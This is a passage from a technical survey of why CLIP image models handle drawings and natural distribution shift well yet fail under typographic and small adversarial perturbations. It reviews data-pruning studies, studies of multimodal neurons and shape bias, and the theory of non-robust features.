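Deletions this large remove many images that aren't especially close to any test image. The main experiment therefore used a narrower rule, with ImageNet as the yardstick. For each test sketch $t_i$, the researchers found the most similar ImageNet training image and recorded the similarity,

$$s_i=\max_{x\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t_i,x).$$

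They then deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t_i,x)>s_i$ for at least one test sketch. Suppose a test sketch shows a tortoise, and the closest ImageNet photograph has a similarity of 0.60. They would delete a LAION drawing of a tortoise with a similarity of 0.82, but keep a cartoon tortoise at 0.58 and a drawing of a snail at 0.45, unless those were too close to another test sketch. They then added ImageNet's training images, captioned "a photo of a" and the class name. This made each test sketch exactly as far from its nearest training image as it is for a standard ImageNet model.

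The table shows accuracy in percent for a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on each version.

| Training images | Number deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
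| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Deleting the 8.3 million closest training images, about 4% of the total, lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. A standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. The deleted images therefore account for roughly 15% of CLIP's lead on sketches, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that most of the lead must come from other properties of the data.

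Even after pruning, LAION resembles ImageNet-Sketch more than ImageNet does, because the rule matches only the distance to the nearest image and not the number of images almost as close. The pruned LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The researchers also noted that the rule left in drawings of other animals and objects, and that CLIP might combine these with photographs of dogs to recognise a drawn dog.

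### Removing the whole style

Training data has domain contamination if it contains images in the same style as a test set meant to be new to the model, even if they show different things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this contamination by removing all renditions from LAION.

One researcher sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand, labeling those with fine, realistic texture as photographs and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, were labeled ambiguous. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to the 200 million images, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were correct. At its threshold, the photograph classifier accepted only about four in ten photographs, but the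 process still yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

By this count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION, and the estimate rises to 13.9% with looser thresholds. The corresponding figures for ImageNet are 0.4% and 1.2%, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images. LAION therefore contains at least a thousand times as many renditions as ImageNet.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on several sets of 57 million images. They tested the models on ImageNet's test sets and on DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object, shown as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles. Before testing, they also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, because about one in seven images in ImageNet-R was a photograph or ambiguous. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five sets of photographs and seven sets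 of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions and becomes slightly more accurate on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with renditions restores all of the lost accuracy. Fewer renditions would probably be enough, since the random LAION sample contains only about 5 to 8 million and scores almost as high. The ambiguous images in that sample may also contribute to its score.

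Training only on photographs reduced effective robustness on some kinds of shift but not others. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models fell most of the way back to the line for ResNets trained on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, they kept the same effective robustness as CLIP models trained on all of LAION. These three sets consist of photographs, so renditions in the training data probably didn't cause CLIP's lead on them.

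Similar images don't explain that lead either. In the earlier study, LAION's nearest images were about as close to ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A as ImageNet's were. The pruning rule deleted only 266,000 images for ObjectNet, and CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 44.0% to 43.7%. The most plausible remaining cause is that web photographs vary more in background, viewpoint and setting than ImageNet's do. Nobody has tested this by removing, for example, all photographs of objects at odd angles. Such a test would be hard to design because "odd angle" is much harder to define than "drawing", and the photographs in ImageNet-A have no obvious common style.

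### Drawings of other objects

CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches in the first experiment but lost most of it in the second. The composition of the pruned data explains much of the difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the version of LAION from which they had deleted the images closest to all six test sets, and found at least 11 million renditions. The first experiment had removed many drawings that closely matched the test images, but it had left other renditions from which CLIP could learn the style.

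Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs renditions in its training data, but not close matches for each test image. To recognise a drawing of a tortoise without a close match, it has to combine what it learns about tortoises from photographs with what it learns about drawing from pictures of other things, which researchers call compositional generalisation.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this directly on small CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders. All the models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs and on DomainNet photographs of every class. The researchers chose 15 test classes, including axe, banana, penguin and traffic light, and controlled which of DomainNet's other styles appeared in training and for which classes. Each test used only images of those 15 classes in the style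 under study, but the model chose among all 345 class names. Accuracy is in percent.

| Renditions added to the photographs | Clip art | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| Other styles, all classes | 27.4 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| Test style, 330 other classes | 17.1 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| Other styles and test style, without the 15 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 28.1 | 1.7 |
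| The same, with the 15 classes in the test style | 36.6 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

Training on clip art, paintings and the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though no sketches were added. The model generalised somewhat to a new style, helped by the resemblance between styles. Clip art and paintings contributed most to the gain, and infographics and doodles contributed little or nothing.

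Adding sketches of the 330 other classes did not help, which is surprising if CLIP recombines styles and objects freely. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in its training data showed one of those 330 classes, so it tended to choose one of them for any sketch. To test this, they replaced the sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which is about 70% of the way from the accuracy without renditions in training (19.5%) to the accuracy with sketches of the test classes themselves (44.3%).

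The pruned LAION resembles this more favourable case, because the drawings left in it show many things besides ImageNet's classes. Kempf and colleagues therefore suggest that pruning did so little harm because of compositional generalisation. They do not claim to have proved this, and the many remaining images just inside the pruning limit are another possible reason.

Recombination failed badly with doodles. After training on other styles and on doodles of the 330 classes, the model labelled 50.7% of doodles of those classes correctly but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 held-out classes. It had learned to recognise particular kinds of doodle but nothing general about doodles. Removing words such as "doodle" from the captions brought the image vectors of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the held-out classes fell to 0.7%. Inside the image encoder, doodles also shared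 fewer important neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with one another.

Work on combinations of objects and attributes also finds that CLIP can recombine what it has learned, within limits. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected images with combinations of objects that never appeared together in the training data. They could accurately predict CLIP's performance on these images from how often each object appeared in the training data. If CLIP had only memorised whole scenes, these frequencies should have predicted its performance poorly.

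The variety of combinations in training seems to matter more than the number of images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately and found that variety drove success on new combinations. They also tested pretrained CLIP and DINO models, which did better than chance but far from perfectly. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports on small CLIP-style networks trained on artificial scenes with 125,000 possible objects, each a combination of simpler concepts. When training covered 40% of these objects instead of 30%, accuracy on the remaining ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect. A web collection with many drawings could still cover too few combinations in some styles to reach such a threshold.

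### Mixing data sources

*Quality Not Quantity* found that adding variety by combining several web sources did not make CLIP more robust than the best single source did. It trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources: Flickr (YFCC), LAION, Conceptual Captions, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources followed the same trend line.

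Training on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION produced a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture, so the extra data raised accuracy without raising effective robustness. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same line as the equal mixture.

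A simplified model with two classes and linear classifiers shows why. Represent a training source by a direction $\theta$, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the directions that separate the classes in the ordinary and the shifted test. On the probit scale, shifted accuracy is then approximately a fixed multiple of ordinary accuracy,

$$m(\theta)=\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)},$$

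where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how cleanly the classes separate in the two tests. The amount of training data and the training algorithm cancel out. Mixing two sources averages their directions.

Suppose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have length one and $\rho_1=\rho_2$. A source of photographs has dot products of 4 with $\theta_1$ and 1 with $\theta_2$, so its slope is 0.25. A source of drawings has dot products of 2 and 2, so its slope is 1. An equal mixture of the two has dot products of 3 and 1.5, so its slope is 0.5. A classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy would then have 60% accuracy under shift if trained on the photographs, 69% if trained on the mixture, and 84% if trained on the drawings.

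This dilution affects effective robustness but does not necessarily lower accuracy. In the LAION experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The text of their paper gives the best overall balance as one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio.

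The linear model also predicts that filtering a noisy source with a more robust model makes a model trained on the result more robust. LAION's makers filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP, so some of the robustness of models trained on LAION, including those trained only on its photographs, may come indirectly from OpenAI's private data.

### Objections to the contamination account

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* concludes that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation to new styles. The evidence mostly supports this for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP trained only on photographs still labels 17.8% of renditions correctly, far more than chance, but most of this transfer is not specific to CLIP. Standard ImageNet models also recognise some drawings, and the photograph-only CLIP models lie only slightly above them on the effective robustness plots.

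On a separate test set of LAION images, 95% of those the domain classifiers accepted as photographs were photographs. If the same rate holds for all 57 million, nearly 3 million of them are renditions or ambiguous images. Removing these should, if anything, lower the score of 17.8%, which would strengthen the conclusion. The human labels also contain some error, but when two more annotators relabelled the 3,000 test images, the majority vote matched the original labels on 93% of them.

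The strict thresholds also removed most ambiguous images and many ordinary photographs, so the photograph set differs from LAION in more than its lack of drawings. Results from the models trained on mixtures mostly resolve this objection, because those models also lacked the ambiguous images, and 13 million clear renditions were enough to restore accuracy. The photographs are also unlikely to include too few of the tested objects, because the photograph-only model did best on photographs. However, the researchers did not check whether the photographs and renditions show the same mix of objects.

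Scale is a more serious limitation. All these models use the small ViT-B/32 encoder and were trained on at most 57 million images, about a seventh of what OpenAI used. As the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the photograph-only models stayed at around 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally many LAION images on most cleaned rendition sets. If that ratio held for OpenAI's best CLIP model, which scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R, a version trained only on photographs would score about 36%, close to the 37.7% of the ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy. This is a long extrapolation to a much larger network, and nobody outside OpenAI can count the renditions in CLIP's training data.

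Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, made an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet instead of training a new model. They trained its image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while also training it on other captioned images to preserve its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on its clip art from 64.3% to 53.0%. But accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch hardly changed (32.3% to 30.7%). The procedure damaged recognition of DomainNet images in particular and did not remove drawing as a style, so it provides little evidence of how a CLIP model that never trained on drawings would perform.

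Having similar images in the training data may also matter less than how well the model learned from them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied CLIP models after further training on images in several styles. A test image's similarity to its nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. The cosine similarity between the image and its correct class description, measured before the further training, was a much better predictor, with accuracy ranging from almost zero at low similarity to nearly perfect at high similarity. This result is partly circular, because CLIP probably already classifies an image correctly if its vector lies close to the right description. Still, it shows that the further training seldom taught the model to classify images that CLIP had not already learned to match with their class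 names.

Results on corrupted images also count against exposure as a complete explanation. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that web collections contain blurred images and JPEG artefacts, so the usual test corruptions are not new to models trained on those collections. Yet in the RoZ benchmark, CLIP kept less of its accuracy under JPEG compression than standard models did. Li and colleagues also designed six distortions that should be new even to a model trained on LAION. Current models found these hard, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Some vision models can therefore cope with changes that were probably absent from their training data, even though gaps in CLIP's training data explain much of its difficulty with drawings and perhaps some of its weakness to adversarial perturbations.

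## What features CLIP learns

Varied training images account for most of CLIP's ability to recognise drawings, but they do not explain what its image encoder responds to in a sketched dog. In machine learning, a feature is any quantity that a network computes from a picture, such as how furry something looks or how closely a region resembles a muzzle. CLIP might recognise the sketch by the same features that people use, but then we would need to explain why a pixel pattern too faint to see can override them.

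### Neurons that respond to drawings and words

The best evidence for human-like features in CLIP comes from individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) collected the pictures that most strongly activated neurons in the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". A face neuron in Inception v1, an older ImageNet classifier, did not respond significantly to drawn faces or to text.

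Looking only at the strongest responses can make a neuron seem more selective than it is. The researchers therefore hand-labelled about 650 pictures from the whole activation range of a neuron that responded to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, and caricatures and effigies activated it too. In a sample of 50 neurons, 76% had a clear interpretation and another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

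Some of CLIP's neurons respond to how a picture is drawn or rendered, whatever it shows. CLIP therefore represents style and content partly separately. This fits Kempf and colleagues' finding that CLIP can sometimes recognise a familiar object in a style it has only seen applied to other things.

These neurons also carry much of the information needed for classification. Goh and colleagues fitted a classifier that used only about three neurons per ImageNet class. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 56.4% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. This test used photographs, so it does not show how much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on the same neurons.

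Goh and colleagues see such features as a natural result of matching pictures to text. Captioning a photograph of a politician or a superhero requires knowing who it is, and the caption would be much the same for a cartoon of them. But captions may not be necessary for recognising drawings, since Fang and colleagues found that networks trained on labels were about as robust as CLIP models trained on the same web pictures.

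### Typographic attacks

A neuron that responds to both an object and its written name gives an attacker an easy way to fool CLIP. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post about the same research, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP label it a piggy bank. Such typographic attacks also work when the text is handwritten on paper and stuck to the object.

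Goh and colleagues printed a word in the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, covering 7% to 8% of the pixels. CLIP then classified 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers when the word was "trash", 62.2% as great white sharks when it was "shark", and 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow". The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these rates overstate the effect of an average word.

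In the RoZ benchmark, Wang and colleagues instead chose a wrong class name at random for each picture in the ImageNet validation set. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how often CLIP answered with the written name.

| Architecture | Standard, no text | Standard, wrong name | CLIP, no text | CLIP, wrong name | CLIP gives written name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 68.7 | 59.9 | 22.6 | 40.4 |
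| ResNet-101 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 25.3 | 37.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 80.1 | 66.9 | 45.6 | 25.1 |

The standard models gave the written name for at most 0.03% of the pictures, so they probably lost accuracy only because the letters covered part of the object. Wang and colleagues report that text reduced CLIP's average accuracy by 34.7 points compared with standard models across ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (the four matched pairs in their results give 37.5). This figure is the gap between the two kinds of model, not the drop from CLIP's own accuracy without text. On ImageNet, CLIP was already 16 points behind without text. Adding text lowered accuracy by an average of 28.5 points for CLIP and 5.5 for the standard models, so CLIP lost 23 points more.

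The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the text hides much of the object. The standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 13.9%, although it gave the written name for only 8.2% of pictures, compared with 99.4% for CLIP's version.

Caption training offers an explanation for why written words in an image can mislead CLIP. Posters, book covers and packaging often show words that also appear in their captions. Reading those words helps CLIP pick the right caption, so the contrastive loss rewards it. Training on ImageNet's class labels does little to teach a model to connect the letters of "pizza" with photographs of pizza. Pixel perturbations defeat both CLIP and label-trained classifiers, so captions cannot be the basic cause of that vulnerability.

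The comparison is not fully controlled because CLIP also trained on different images. Web-DINO learned without captions to answer questions about text in images, so a network can learn to represent writing from images alone. But it still needs something to connect a written word with the object it names, and captions provide that connection in CLIP.

In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced the failure to attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers. Attention heads move information between parts of the image, and these ones pick up written text and pass it on to the final image vector. Suppressing them, without retraining, improved results on a 100-class typographic version of ImageNet by up to 19.6% while keeping accuracy on ordinary pictures high.

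### Shape, texture and fine detail

A pencil sketch keeps a dog's outline and loses its fur, so a network that relies on shape should handle sketches better than one that relies on texture. The usual test combines the two in one picture, for example by giving the outline of a cat the skin of an elephant. If a model answers "cat" for some of these pictures and "elephant" for others, its shape bias is

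$$\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}.$$

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people, 22% for a standard ResNet-50 and about 60% for CLIP's ViT-L/14. Much of the gap between the two networks may come from architecture, since Vision Transformers tend to rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared CLIP with supervised models of the same architecture and found that CLIP's shape bias was higher by only 7% and 12%.

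CLIP can also recognise renditions well without a strong shape bias. CLIP's ResNet-50 has a shape bias of only about 21%, almost the same as the standard ResNet-50's, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 25 percentage points higher. Tu and colleagues found a strong shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders, but their sample included newer designs than the ResNet-50.

Tu and colleagues suspect that matching pictures with text causes CLIP's shape bias, partly because model size alone doesn't explain it. Of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million pairs, the larger had a shape bias of 54% and the smaller 63%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the bias, especially at high image resolution. One large model had a shape bias of 51% after fine-tuning on images 224 pixels wide and 42% at 336 pixels, although its ImageNet accuracy was a point higher at 336. Their longer follow-up, *Toward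 a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), found that fine-tuning with CLIP's own contrastive loss preserved the bias.

A network with a low shape bias can still encode shape. Gavrikov and colleagues found both shape and texture information in the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures. By changing only the wording of the question, they moved the shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy.

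The shape bias measure also ignores every picture for which a model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can have a high shape bias and still recognise few shapes. Relying more on shape does not protect CLIP from adversarial attack either, since the ViT-L/14 still fails completely at a perturbation size of 2/255.

In *Understanding CLIP Robustness*, Galindo and Faria tested sensitivity to coarse and fine detail by adding one regular wave pattern at a time to each image. CLIP's ViT-B/32 made fewer errors than a standard ResNet-50 when the waves were very fine, but more when they were broad. They suggest that CLIP relies more on coarse structure and that this may help it under natural shift. They also point out that CLIP still fails under attack, so sensitivity to fine patterns cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability.

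The link with natural robustness is weak, because the two models also differ in architecture. In RoZ's matched comparisons, CLIP was less robust than standard models to JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, and slightly more robust to fog. A network can tolerate an added fine pattern and still depend on the detail that compression removes. But the fog results are harder to reconcile with the idea that CLIP is especially weak against broad changes.

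### Outlier features and the number of concepts

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for properties of the image vector that distinguish robust models from others. They studied 39 models, including CLIP models trained on several web collections, the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, standard classifiers, and the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions. They measured effective robustness on the five natural shifts from ImageNet, without adversarial attacks.

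One property stood out. In many of the robust models, a few components of the image vector were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call these outlier features and detect them by the kurtosis of the vector. For an image vector with components $h_1,\dots,h_d$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

which they averaged over ImageNet's test pictures. Components that follow a normal distribution give a value of about 3. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to extremes. In a vector of 512 components, moving a single one to ten times the standard deviation of the others raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 16.

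Only robust zero-shot models had a kurtosis well above 3, and not all of them did. The pattern also held for CoCa, a related model that learns from captioned pictures. Fine-tuning the larger version of CoCa on ImageNet lowered its kurtosis from 15.5 to 4.6 and its effective robustness from 34 points to 21. When the researchers averaged the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models in different proportions, kurtosis and effective robustness rose and fell together.

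This correlation does not show that outlier features make CLIP robust. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, varied training datasets could produce both the outlier features and the robustness. Fine-tuned CLIP models also keep roughly half of their effective robustness after the outlier features have disappeared, so at least that half does not depend on them. A causal test would remove the outlier components from a robust model and measure whether its effective robustness falls.

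Researchers removed directions from CLIP's image vector, starting with those that mattered least for classification. About 20% of the directions were enough to preserve both accuracy and effective robustness. This locates CLIP's robustness in a small part of the vector but doesn't show that the outliers produce it.

The most important direction often encoded texture. In both of OpenAI's smaller Vision Transformers, it best separated pictures with "meshed", "flecked" or "perforated" surfaces from other pictures. After fine-tuning, it encoded more concrete things, such as tennis courts. This is a reason not to describe CLIP as having simply replaced texture with shape.

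Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many concepts each model encoded. They used 63,305 pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, colours and materials. For each direction the classifier used, they checked how well a picture's position along it predicted whether a concept was present. They counted a concept as encoded if the prediction's average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.9.

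Zero-shot CLIP models encoded more concepts than standard classifiers, but so did two of the three non-robust models trained on ImageNet-Captions. One of those two learned from picture titles alone, the other from titles and descriptions. The third, which also learned from users' tags, encoded barely more concepts than a standard ResNet-50. The number of concepts therefore seems to depend on the captions and does not track robustness to natural shift.

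Most CLIP models encoded more than ten concepts per direction on average, so a single direction rarely has one clear meaning. Attackers can also exploit this overlap. Researchers have listed unrelated concepts that activate the same neuron, then fooled CLIP by generating images that contain the misleading concept.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks meant to separate such concepts. They learn to rebuild each CLIP vector from a few directions out of a much larger set, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept. Researchers have trained a single autoencoder on both image and text vectors, so that the same directions describe pictures and captions. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* mentions a defence against attacks that use written text, which Joseph and colleagues built in 2025 with sparse autoencoders. These tools make CLIP's concepts easier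 to find and edit, but a pixel perturbation may still easily reverse a concept that people can name.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a precise definition of fragile features. Take two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and a feature $f$ scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho>0$

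$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, so that for some $\gamma>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label but can be reversed by an attacker. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones.

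To show that such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that appeared to have the wrong labels. They perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the classifier now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

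With randomly chosen wrong classes, the new network labelled 63.3% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every picture of one class got the same wrong label. For example, all dogs were labelled as cats. A network that learned from what people see would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures.

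Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had some adversarial robustness, so robustness depends on the features in the data as well as the training method.

Some adversarial examples don't work through predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of a particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that other researchers could construct adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful.

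Non-robust features don't help every training method equally. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023) built pictures containing only the non-robust features of a label-trained classifier, then trained other networks on them using different methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, label training reached 64.5% of its accuracy on normal pictures, while SimCLR, the contrastive method that uses no captions, reached 7.4% of its own. With robust features, SimCLR reached 77.5%.

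Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This fits RoZ's finding that perturbations computed on a label-trained ResNet-152 did little harm to CLIP. CLIP still seems to have non-robust features, because an attacker who uses CLIP's gradient defeats it easily, but they may differ from the ResNet's. SimCLR is only a partial guide to CLIP, which also learns from text.

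Galindo and Faria looked for robust features in CLIP by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until CLIP assigned a high probability to a chosen class. This procedure produces recognisable feathers, eyes and noses when applied to an adversarially trained network, but with CLIP it produced noise, even though that probability rose from about 3% to 99.997%.

They conclude that a model can withstand natural shift without robust features. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that CLIP's confidence can rise without any recognisable feature appearing in the picture. CLIP might still have robust features, since the search could have raised confidence without using them. They tested only one CLIP model, and Goh and colleagues did obtain recognisable pictures by optimising images for individual CLIP neurons.

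Robust and non-robust features may also be hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter such a part without changing the animal as a whole.

### A feature that survives a change of style but not a perturbation

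A small example shows how a feature can be both human-like and fragile. Suppose a network has to distinguish tortoises ($y=1$) from sea turtles ($y=-1$). Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the animal has the outline of a tortoise and −1 if it has the outline of a sea turtle. Now lay an imaginary checkerboard over the picture, with one pixel per square, and let $c(x)$ be the average colour value on the white squares minus the average on the black ones, measured in steps out of 255. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so take $c(x)$ to be zero for all unaltered pictures. The network computes

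$$f(x)=s(x)+c(x)$$

and answers "tortoise" if the result is positive. An attacker lowers every white square by one step and raises every black square by one step, which makes $c(x)$ equal to −2.

| Picture of a tortoise | $s(x)$ | $c(x)$ | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sketch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph, perturbed by 1/255 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sketch, perturbed by 1/255 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

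The opposite perturbation works on sea turtles. The average of $y\,f(x)$ is therefore 1 on both photographs and sketches, but −1 under attack. Accuracy is 100% in both styles, but 0% under perturbations of at most 1/255. Turning a photograph into a sketch can change a colour value by more than 100 steps without affecting $f$, while a suitable change of one step reverses its sign.

More varied training pictures would not correct this network. It already classifies every photograph and sketch correctly, and $c(x)$ is also zero for embroidery and woodcuts as long as neighbouring pixels remain similar. Adversarial training would penalise the dependence on $c(x)$, because it would include pictures in which the checkerboard affects the classification.

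The example also shows why the evidence from multimodal neurons is compatible with CLIP's collapse under attack. Anyone who studied $f$ by collecting the photographs and drawings that activate it would call it a tortoise detector, which is accurate for unaltered pictures.

The checkerboard in this example predicts nothing about ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues note that their definition of a non-robust feature allows such mixtures of a robust signal and a useless fragile one. But a network trained on mislabelled pictures that differed only in their checkerboards would learn nothing about real tortoises. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained did learn to classify ordinary pictures, so at least some of the fragile patterns in their data were predictive.

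The same experiment could show which explanation fits CLIP better. Researchers would perturb pictures until CLIP matched them to wrong captions, train a new CLIP model on the perturbed pictures and their wrong captions, and test it on ordinary pictures. High accuracy would mean that CLIP's weak points include features that help it recognise things, while accuracy near chance would suggest blind spots like the checkerboard.

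## Why tiny optimised changes succeed where large natural ones fail

A photograph and a pencil sketch of the same tortoise can differ by more than 100 steps in most of their colour values, and CLIP often labels both correctly. Yet an adversarial perturbation of only one step per value makes it mislabel almost every picture. This is partly because an attacker can choose the sign of each of 150,528 small changes so that all their effects add up, while the effects of changes made without regard to the network mostly cancel.

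### Adding up 150,528 small contributions

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the colour values, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with $n=150{,}528$ weights, and its answer changes when the score falls below zero. The most damaging change within the budget $\varepsilon$ lowers every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and raises every value that has a negative one. The score then falls by

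$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

If coin tosses decide the signs instead, the average effect is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

The ratio of these two norms is the attacker's advantage over chance. It equals 1 if the score depends on a single colour value and $\sqrt n\approx 388$ if all the weights are equally large. Weights drawn from a normal distribution have an average absolute value of about 0.80 standard deviations, which gives a ratio of about 310.

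Random signs would therefore need an amplitude of 310 steps to match a one-step attack, but a colour value can change by at most 255 steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability that random signs reach even a tenth of the worst-case effect is less than 1 in $10^{208}$.

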